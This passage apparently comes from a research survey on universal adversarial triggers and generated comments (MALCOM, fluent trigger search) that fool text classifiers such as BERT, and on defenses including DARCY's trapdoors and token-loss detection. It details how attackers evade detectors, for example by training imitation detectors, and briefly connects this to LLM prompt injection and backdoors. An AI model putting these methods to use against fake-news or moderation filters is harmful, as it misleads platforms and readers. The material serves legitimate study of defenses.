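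Still, limiting the number of changed words is a reasonable way to hold the visible damage constant, and the comparison leaves out the trigger's main advantage, which is that it needs no queries once it has been prepared. TextFooler needed 166 queries per short review against BERT. At that rate, altering 10,000 reviews would take about 1.7 million queries, each of which the classifier's operator could notice.

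Le and colleagues also tried a three-token trigger on a fake-news classifier with an accuracy of 75%. Adding the trigger to the end of any article reduced accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. They asked 78 people to rate the readability of articles from 1 to 10, and the trigger changed the average rating by at most 0.7 points. In articles of 50 words, the rating rose slightly. But an article can stay readable with three odd words at the end, and the participants did not have to say whether anything looked suspicious.

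### MALCOM: a network that writes comments

Input-agnostic attacks can also use a trained generator. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) built one to attack fake-news detectors that use readers' comments as evidence. An attacker may not control the article, but anyone can post a comment under it.

MALCOM's generator receives an article and writes a comment one word at a time. During training, it adjusts its output to meet four goals at once:

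- predict the words of real comments on similar articles;
- mislead a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated comments from real ones;
- stay close to the topics of the articles' headlines;
- make a fake-news detector give the label that the attacker wants.

For a new article, MALCOM generates several comments and chooses the one closest to the article's topic. Under the headline "why hollywood won't cast renee zellweger anymore", it wrote "why do we need to ruin this season".

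The experiments used collections of celebrity news (GossipCop) and rumours about breaking news (PHEME). The attacker trained on one detector, then tried the comments on five others. The simplest method copied a real comment from a related article that had the desired label. HotFlip, TextBugger and the universal trigger each altered that comment. The table shows how often each method produced the desired label.

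| Method | GossipCop, known detector | GossipCop, average of five others | PHEME, known detector | PHEME, average of five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied comment | 49.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| With HotFlip | 80.3% | 82.0% | 95.8% | 81.9% |
| With TextBugger | 74.9% | 76.7% | 97.5% | 81.7% |
| With universal trigger | 92.9% | 77.0% | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| MALCOM | **98.1%** | **92.1%** | 96.6% | **86.5%** |

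MALCOM transferred best. The universal trigger lost the most effectiveness on other detectors, where it was only a few points better than the copied comment. This is a much weaker result than Wallace and colleagues found for inference, but the conditions were also stricter because the trigger could use only 30 words associated with the article's subject, to keep comments on topic. MALCOM's high success rates are partly due to weak detectors. Copied comments also changed the detectors' predictions easily, and no detector was more than 78% accurate before the attacks.

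In another test, a filter in front of the detector removed any comment that was too far from the article's topic or in which Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser found more than one suspicious word. The success rates of HotFlip and TextBugger fell by about two thirds, while MALCOM remained the most successful attack. The word recogniser removed MALCOM's comments less often than real ones.

However, the word recogniser also removed about a third of the real comments, because people write carelessly on social media. A platform could not use a spelling check that removes so many real comments, so this result only weakly supports the claim that such checks catch misspellings easily.

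People also had trouble recognising MALCOM's comments. In 46 responses, they correctly identified a comment as machine-written 60.9% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. With so few responses, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to recognise them.

### Fluent triggers

"Zoning tapping fiennes" contains no misspelling, but it is easy to spot. Song and colleagues found that its words occur an average of 14 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews. They developed Natural Universal Trigger Search to find phrases that look more like English.

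Instead of choosing the words one by one, their method uses a text generator trained on a billion words. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a phrase. The search adjusts these numbers in the direction that most increases the victim classifier's loss, but never moves far from the starting point, because the generator writes poor English when the numbers are unusual. Song and colleagues repeated this from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by

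m₁ + 0.05 · m₂

where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy with the trigger and m₂ is how improbable GPT-2 finds each word on average. Low values are better for both.

The table compares eight-word triggers from this method with those from Wallace and colleagues' search. Both searches excluded sentiment words when attacking the review classifier.

| Correct label | Accuracy without trigger | Wallace and colleagues | Natural Universal Trigger Search |
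|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 89.00% | 15.51% | 26.95% |
| Negative review | 82.57% | 2.85% | 8.55% |
| Entailment | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neutral | 86.52% | 0.00% | 3.26% |
| Contradiction | 79.83% | 23.02% | 26.78% |

The fluent triggers were slightly less effective. The one for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". When people compared a trigger from each method, they judged the fluent one more natural 77.8% of the time and the other one more natural 10.9% of the time.

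People who judged texts one at a time called 83.1% of unaltered texts natural, 44.3% of those with a fluent trigger, and 22.8% of those with one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers. A fluent trigger can still be unrelated to the review that follows it.

One grammar checker found only slightly fewer errors in the fluent triggers for reviews than in the other triggers (12.5 versus 15.6 per 100 words). On the inference task, however, GPT-2 assigned the fluent triggers higher probability than the ordinary sentences, so a perplexity check would be unlikely to flag them. Song and colleagues compared averages and did not set a threshold, so their results give no true or false positive rates.

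The triggers also worked on other models and data. Those built on a recurrent network lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and by 51 points on negative ones. Triggers built on a classifier for short film reviews lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on long reviews by 18 to 29 points.

Xu and colleagues tried a simpler way to make triggers less conspicuous, which was to exclude word fragments. The search on their BERT model often picked fragments, which participants said stood out as spelling errors in a legal text. Excluding them made the attack slightly less effective and the trigger harder to find. When 19 participants had to pick out the altered sentence among four, their accuracy was on average 21% higher for triggers that could contain fragments.

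Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted Wallace and colleagues' search to common sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and penalised phrases with high perplexity under GPT-2. One resulting trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The best triggers reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, and on negative ones from 89% to 12%.

These phrases are grammatical, but they consist of words that Wallace and colleagues excluded. A favourable review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" contradicts itself, so a reader might also be unsure how to label it. Arockiaraj and colleagues, who describe the study as project work, did not test a detector or ask readers for their judgment. Their results show that short grammatical phrases can change a sentiment classifier's answer, but not that they are hard to detect or leave the correct label unchanged.

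### Why researchers developed these attacks

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for studying universal triggers. The attacker needs no access to the target model during the attack, anyone can use a trigger once it is public, and triggers often transfer between models. A phrase that works on any input also reveals general patterns that a model has learned, as the trigger "nobody" did. None of these reasons involves spelling or semantic checks, so universal triggers presumably did not arise because those checks caught per-input edits.

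They do not claim that triggers are hard to detect, and they leave the search for grammatical ones to future work. They do not cite TextBugger, DeepWordBug, or Pruthi and colleagues' defense against misspellings. They describe triggers as a text version of universal perturbations, which researchers first developed for images. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern of small pixel changes that misleads a classifier on most photographs, so spelling checks don't apply to it. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* dates these perturbations to 2017.

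The dates also make the claim unlikely, especially for semantic analysis:

| Date | Attacks on single texts | Universal or generated attacks | Detectors and correctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | HotFlip (December) | Universal perturbations for images | |
| 2018 | DeepWordBug, TextBugger (December) | | Spelling correctors tested on both attacks |
| 2019 | TextFooler (July) | Behjati and colleagues' word sequences, universal triggers (August) | Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser |
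| 2020 | | Natural Universal Trigger Search (May), MALCOM (September) | FGWS, DARCY (November) |
| 2026 | | Arockiaraj and colleagues' triggers (May) | RTD-Guard |

Wallace and colleagues released their paper about a month after TextFooler and before FGWS existed. Spelling correctors already existed, so researchers could have designed triggers to evade them, but nothing in the paper suggests that they did.

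Other universal attacks were designed to fix weaknesses in earlier ones. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, from October 2019, argues that the words Behjati and colleagues add are unlikely to preserve a text's syntax or meaning. Its attack instead shifts the embedding of every word by the same small vector, which reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 58.5% at the largest shift tested. Song and colleagues, and later Arockiaraj and colleagues, did try to avoid detection, but they were responding to the conspicuous wording of earlier triggers.

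MALCOM fits the claim best. Le, Wang and Lee trained its generator to avoid spelling errors and stay on topic because, they write, a word recogniser or even a person can easily filter out misspelt edits such as "f@ke". They also tested it against such a filter. But they list the universal trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" among the attacks that people can easily notice, so they were not simply replacing per-input search with a universal method. They also had a separate reason for generating comments, since an attacker usually cannot edit an article that someone else has published.

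### Why HotFlip is a per-input attack

HotFlip attacks an already trained classifier one text at a time. It computes the gradient for a single text, chooses edits for that text alone, and carries nothing over to the next input. The trigger search borrows HotFlip's gradient approximation but averages the gradient over many texts and keeps the resulting phrase, which makes the attack universal. Lists of learned attacks sometimes include HotFlip, perhaps because it uses gradients and the trigger search borrows from it. MALCOM's comparison of attack methods instead lists the universal trigger and MALCOM as methods that generalise through learning, and HotFlip and TextBugger as methods that do not.

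## DARCY: testing spelling and semantic checks on universal triggers

A universal trigger adds a few words to a text and leaves the original intact, so a detector has to recognise words that do not belong. Le and colleagues tested how well a spelling check and a semantic check do this, as baselines for their own detector, DARCY, which plants decoy words in the classifier for the trigger search to find.

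The DARCY experiments tested a recurrent network, a convolutional network and BERT on four datasets: MR and SST, which contain short film reviews; AG-News; and Subjectivity, which contains sentences that state either an opinion or a fact. The average text length in each dataset is between 19 and 38 words.

In the harder of two main tests, the attacker skipped the 20 most promising candidates at each step of the trigger search, which produces less obvious triggers. The table gives the AUC of both checks on these triggers.

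| Texts | Spelling, recurrent | Spelling, convolutional | Spelling, BERT | Similarity, recurrent | Similarity, convolutional | Similarity, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 51.9% | 57.3% | 51.8% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| SST | 53.8% | 56.1% | 53.2% | 60.8% | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| Subjectivity | 57.6% | 55.0% | 53.1% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 65.7% |
| AG-News | 56.0% | 53.7% | 54.4% | 88.6% | 69.4% | 60.0% |

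### Why the spelling check fails

The spelling check was Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, which guesses the word a writer intended. It did little better than chance in every test, including those on ordinary triggers, where its AUC was between 50.2% and 59.8%.

The recogniser flagged texts almost at random. On MR reviews with the recurrent network, it flagged 47.0% of the texts with a trigger and 43.0% of those without one. The attacker picks trigger words from the classifier's vocabulary, which comes from its training texts, so most triggers are real words. TextFooler's synonyms also get past a spelling check because they are real words.

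Names and rare words in ordinary text add to the problem. The rate of unfamiliar words in Pruthi and colleagues' film reviews implies that about 64% of ordinary 19-word reviews contain at least one. Adding three words that are just as likely to be unfamiliar would raise that figure only to about 70%, so the check could barely distinguish the altered reviews from ordinary ones.

Some triggers do contain non-words, because the vocabularies they are drawn from contain them. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information*, ran the trigger search on a Yelp review classifier and got "STALE LeKisha people.Tons sigothers". A dictionary lookup would flag most of that phrase. On news articles, one of their triggers was "1.5B. CRC32 Firaxis", but ordinary news also contains figures, codes and company names.

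### Why the similarity check is uneven

The semantic check removes the first few words suspected of being a trigger and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how far the text's embedding moves. The defender doesn't need the original text to do this.

The similarity check assumes that an unrelated phrase affects the embedding more than a text's own words do. Removing "zoning tapping fiennes" from "zoning tapping fiennes this movie is awesome" leaves a complete sentence about a film. But removing three words from the ordinary text "this movie is awesome" leaves only "awesome" and may change the embedding just as much. The check wrongly flagged 23% to 58% of ordinary texts, depending on the collection and the classifier.

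It worked best on news, probably for two reasons. News texts are about twice as long as the film reviews, so removing the first few words takes away less of an ordinary article's content. A trigger that makes a business article look like sports news is also likely to be off topic, whereas a trigger like "charming" fits any film review.

Detection also depends on the classifier, because each classifier has its own triggers. On the same news collection, the AUC was 88.6% for the recurrent network and 60.0% for BERT. Even in the best case, the check caught 90.5% of the texts with triggers but also flagged 22.7% of the ordinary ones, which is far too many for most filters.

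Le and colleagues did not run the same two detectors on TextBugger or TextFooler, so these results do not show that triggers are harder to detect than per-input edits. They also did not test any checks based on perplexity or word frequency, the kinds of semantic analysis that seem best suited to detecting a string of unrelated words.

### How DARCY sets its traps

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders so that the defender can observe them. DARCY applies this idea to a classifier. Shan and colleagues had already built a similar defense for image classifiers, using randomly chosen decoys.

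DARCY's decoys are words called trapdoors. Le and colleagues illustrate the method with "queen gambit", which protects against attacks that try to make negative texts look positive:

1. Choose "queen gambit" as the trapdoor for the label "positive".
2. Copy some of the negative training texts, add "queen gambit" to each copy, and change its label to "positive".
3. Train the classifier on the original texts and the altered copies together.
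4. Train a second, smaller network to tell the altered copies from the original texts.

The defender repeats the first two steps for every label, with different trapdoors. In the third step, the training minimises

L = L_ordinary + γ · L_trapdoor

where L_ordinary is the classifier's loss on the original texts and L_trapdoor is its loss on the altered copies. The constant γ sets how strongly the copies influence the classifier. Altering about a tenth of the available texts was usually enough.

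The training deliberately makes the classifier vulnerable to "queen gambit". An attacker searches for the trigger phrase with the lowest average loss for the attacker's label, and the training has made that loss very low for "queen gambit". As an invented example, suppose the average loss is 0.30 for the best natural trigger and 0.02 for "queen gambit". A search that follows the gradient will then tend to end at "queen gambit" or at a phrase with a similar effect.

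The second network is the detector. Its input is the output of the classifier's last layer, a list of numbers that summarises the text just before the classifier chooses a label. If G is its estimate of the probability that a text contains a trigger, it learns by minimising

−Σ log G(x′) − Σ log(1 − G(x))

where the first sum runs over the altered copies x′ and the second over the original texts x. (The paper's formula has G and 1 − G the other way round, which does not fit its description of G.) A simple search for the words "queen gambit" would miss triggers that are only close to the trapdoor, but these may still produce a similar pattern in the last layer.

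### Choosing the trapdoors

A word already strongly associated with one label makes a poor trapdoor for the opposite label. For example, it would be hard to train a classifier to treat "awful" as a sign of a positive review while it also learns the opposite from ordinary texts.

DARCY trains the classifier briefly, then tests about 300 candidate words for each trapdoor. It adds each candidate to texts with labels other than the trapdoor's and chooses the word that moves the classifier's last-layer output furthest from what is typical of those labels. To keep trapdoors from interfering with each other, DARCY requires their embeddings to be similar within a label and dissimilar across labels.

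On MR, DARCY chose "reactive" and "utilizing" as trapdoors for the positive label, and "cherry" and "time-vaulting" for the negative one. Finding five trapdoors per label took about 14 seconds on MR and 96 seconds on AG-News. Randomly chosen trapdoors sometimes disrupted the classifier's training and reduced its accuracy on ordinary texts.

Le and colleagues warn that trapdoor selection could also pick words that reflect social biases in the training data. If a trapdoor were the name of a social group, for example, training would strengthen a link between that group and a label.

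### Results with one and five trapdoors

The table shows what share of the texts containing triggers DARCY caught. "Ordinary" triggers come from the usual search, and "less obvious" ones from the search that skips the top candidates. The last column gives the share of texts without triggers that were wrongly flagged in the harder test, with five trapdoors per label.

| Texts | Classifier | Ordinary, one trapdoor | Ordinary, five | Less obvious, one trapdoor | Less obvious, five | False positives |
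|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Recurrent | 100.0% | 99.5% | 50.4% | 87.6% | 2.9% |
| MR | BERT | 84.0% | 100.0% | 50.7% | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| SST | Recurrent | 99.9% | 100.0% | 39.6% | 89.4% | 3.2% |
| SST | BERT | 83.6% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% |
| Subjectivity | Recurrent | 99.2% | 96.0% | 43.9% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Subjectivity | BERT | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.0% | 100.0% | 6.2% |
| AG-News | Recurrent | 99.8% | 99.8% | 88.4% | 99.8% | 9.3% |
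| AG-News | BERT | 78.7% | 95.4% | 40.7% | 94.0% | 0.1% |

One trapdoor is usually enough for ordinary triggers, because the search leads directly to it. When the attacker skips the best candidates, the search often finds another weakness that the detector has not learned to recognise. Five trapdoors give the attacker more decoys to avoid. The 88.4% result for a single trapdoor on AG-News is misleading, because that detector also flagged 80.4% of ordinary articles.

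The convolutional network was harder to protect. With five trapdoors, DARCY caught 71.5% of the less obvious triggers on SST. On AG-News it caught 99.9% but wrongly flagged 14.7% of ordinary articles.

Across all twelve combinations of classifier and collection, five trapdoors on average caught 90% of the less obvious triggers, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages contained a trigger, about 16% of the alarms would be correct. For BERT on AG-News, the false positive rate was only 0.1%, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct.

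The paper's summary of the ordinary triggers is slightly more favourable than its detailed results. Le and colleagues report an average false positive rate below 1%, but the twelve listed rates average 2.3% with one trapdoor and 3.1% with five. They also report that trapdoors improved the classifiers' F1 score on ordinary texts by an average of 0.34%. In the listed scores, however, F1 was on average 0.9 percentage points lower with one trapdoor and 0.4 points lower with five than with none. The largest drop with five trapdoors was 1.8 points, so the loss on ordinary texts is still small.

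A simpler baseline came close to DARCY on BERT. In this baseline, the defender runs the trigger search several times on their own classifier and trains a detector on the resulting triggers, without planting any trapdoors. On BERT, this detector's AUC for less obvious triggers was between 91.1% and 97.5%, and it beat DARCY on MR. On the convolutional network, its AUC was only 61.8% to 80.7%, probably because a few searches did not find all of that network's weaknesses. Planting trapdoors therefore helps most when a classifier has many natural triggers.

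### Attackers who know about the trapdoors

Le and colleagues also tested attackers who knew that the classifier contained trapdoors but had no access to the detector. Such an attacker can train an imitation of the detector and look for triggers that the imitation misses. This reduced detection almost to zero when each label had only one trapdoor. With five per label, DARCY caught about 90% of the triggers in most cases, and with ten or more it caught over 98%.

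Combining this knowledge with the search for less obvious triggers reduced detection by as much as 20% when there were five or fewer trapdoors. Adding more trapdoors restored detection, though the convolutional network needed up to 30 per label.

An attacker who has the detector can search for triggers that both mislead the classifier and pass the detector. Detection fell sharply under this attack regardless of the number of trapdoors, which is unsurprising given Tramèr's argument about robust detectors. DARCY therefore depends on keeping the detector secret, so it suits a company that runs its classifier on its own servers but not one that distributes the whole system to users.

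The trapdoors are difficult to remove from a copy of the classifier without damaging the copy. Le and colleagues deleted up to half of the convolutional network's parameters, starting with the smallest, which lowered its F1 score by an average of 30.5%. The detector's AUC still averaged 93% on three collections, but it fell to chance level on SST.

### Improbable and repeated phrases

DARCY requires the defender to retrain the classifier, but a meaningless phrase may be detectable without a trap. Perplexity should detect such phrases well in short texts. Suppose every word of a 19-word review has a probability of 1/50, and a trigger adds three words with a probability of 1/50,000 each. The perplexity rises from 50 to about 128. In a 200-word review, the same trigger raises it only to about 55, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Fluent triggers would raise perplexity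 less.

A universal trigger also has a weakness that per-input edits do not share, because the attacker reuses the same words. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages of 20 words, and each word of a three-word trigger normally occurs once in 10,000 words. If the words were independent, the phrase would appear by chance an average of 0.0000002 times in all those messages, so a second copy would already be suspicious.

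Real phrases recur far more often than this calculation implies, since people repeat slogans, quotations and signatures. A filter would therefore have to look for phrases that were rare in earlier messages and suddenly became common. It would miss the first few copies, and an attacker could switch between several triggers. But Le and colleagues observed that the search usually converges on a small set of triggers even from different starting phrases, which limits how many an attacker can use. They did not test such a filter.

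### What readers notice

In Le and colleagues' readability study, each of the 78 participants spent at least a minute on a news article before rating it. In one example, the trigger "degrassi choreo oitnb" followed a short item about celebrity couples. The table gives the average ratings out of 10 and the Gunning Fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

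| Length of article | Rating, original | Rating, with trigger | Index, original | Index, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 7.5 | 7.8 | 12 | 13 |
| 100 words | 8.2 | 7.5 | 16 | 17 |
| 250 words | 7.4 | 7.4 | 23 | 23 |
| 500 words | 7.4 | 7.0 | 26 | 26 |

The trigger barely changed the index either, but the index doesn't reflect what the words mean, and neither measure tests detection. With three trapdoors per label, DARCY detected up to 99% of the triggers in these articles.

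People noticed triggers when Song and colleagues asked them whether texts were natural. In Xu and colleagues' study of contracts, participants detected each trigger containing a word fragment or a special token with over 90% accuracy. They found triggers fastest in the middle of a sentence. In both studies, people were told to judge or search for abnormal text, so a casual reader would probably notice fewer triggers.

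### Detection by token loss

Chen and colleagues developed a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged. It removes each token in turn, runs the classifier on the remaining text, and computes a value from the classifier's loss. In ordinary text, these values vary little from word to word. Trigger words stand out because the classifier's wrong answer depends on them.

The detector flags a text if the difference between its highest and lowest values exceeds 1.2. In one example, an attack put "ransacked sorriest garbage" in front of a favourable film review. "Ransacked" had a value of 1.86, while "by", a word from the review itself, had 7.05. The difference of 5.19 is far above the threshold.

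For a recurrent network, the detector caught between 96.2% and 99.6% of the texts with triggers on the three datasets also used to test DARCY. Its false positive rate was 6.8% on AG-News, 16.8% on MR and 28.6% on SST. In a short review, a single ordinary word can affect the classifier's output as much as a trigger does. An extra rule for short texts roughly halved the false positives and reduced detection only slightly.

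Chen and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms DARCY, but the comparison is uneven. The figures they give for DARCY match its results on less obvious triggers, while their own detector was tested on ordinary ones. On ordinary triggers, DARCY with five trapdoors caught 99.5% on MR and 100.0% on SST, with false positive rates of 1.0% and 0.8%. On AG-News the two detectors performed almost equally. Chen and colleagues also tested only successful attacks and ordinary texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which makes detection easier.

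Unlike DARCY, the token-loss detector can be added to a classifier already in use but has to run that classifier once for every token. It also detects per-input attacks. On news articles, it caught an average of 86.8% to 91.0% of TextBugger's texts, depending on the type of edit, and 93.9% of those from PWWS, with false positive rates of about 6%. One semantic check can therefore catch misspellings, synonyms and universal triggers, because all three make the classifier's answer depend unusually heavily on a few words.

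More recent work extends the idea to large language models. *UniGuardian* (2025) groups adversarial text with prompt injection and backdoors, two other attacks that depend on particular words in a model's input. Prompt injection inserts instructions into text that the model processes. A backdoor is a hidden response to certain words, which an attacker trains into the model much as DARCY's defender trains in a trapdoor. UniGuardian's detector covers all three attacks and checks the input in the same pass that generates the model's answer.
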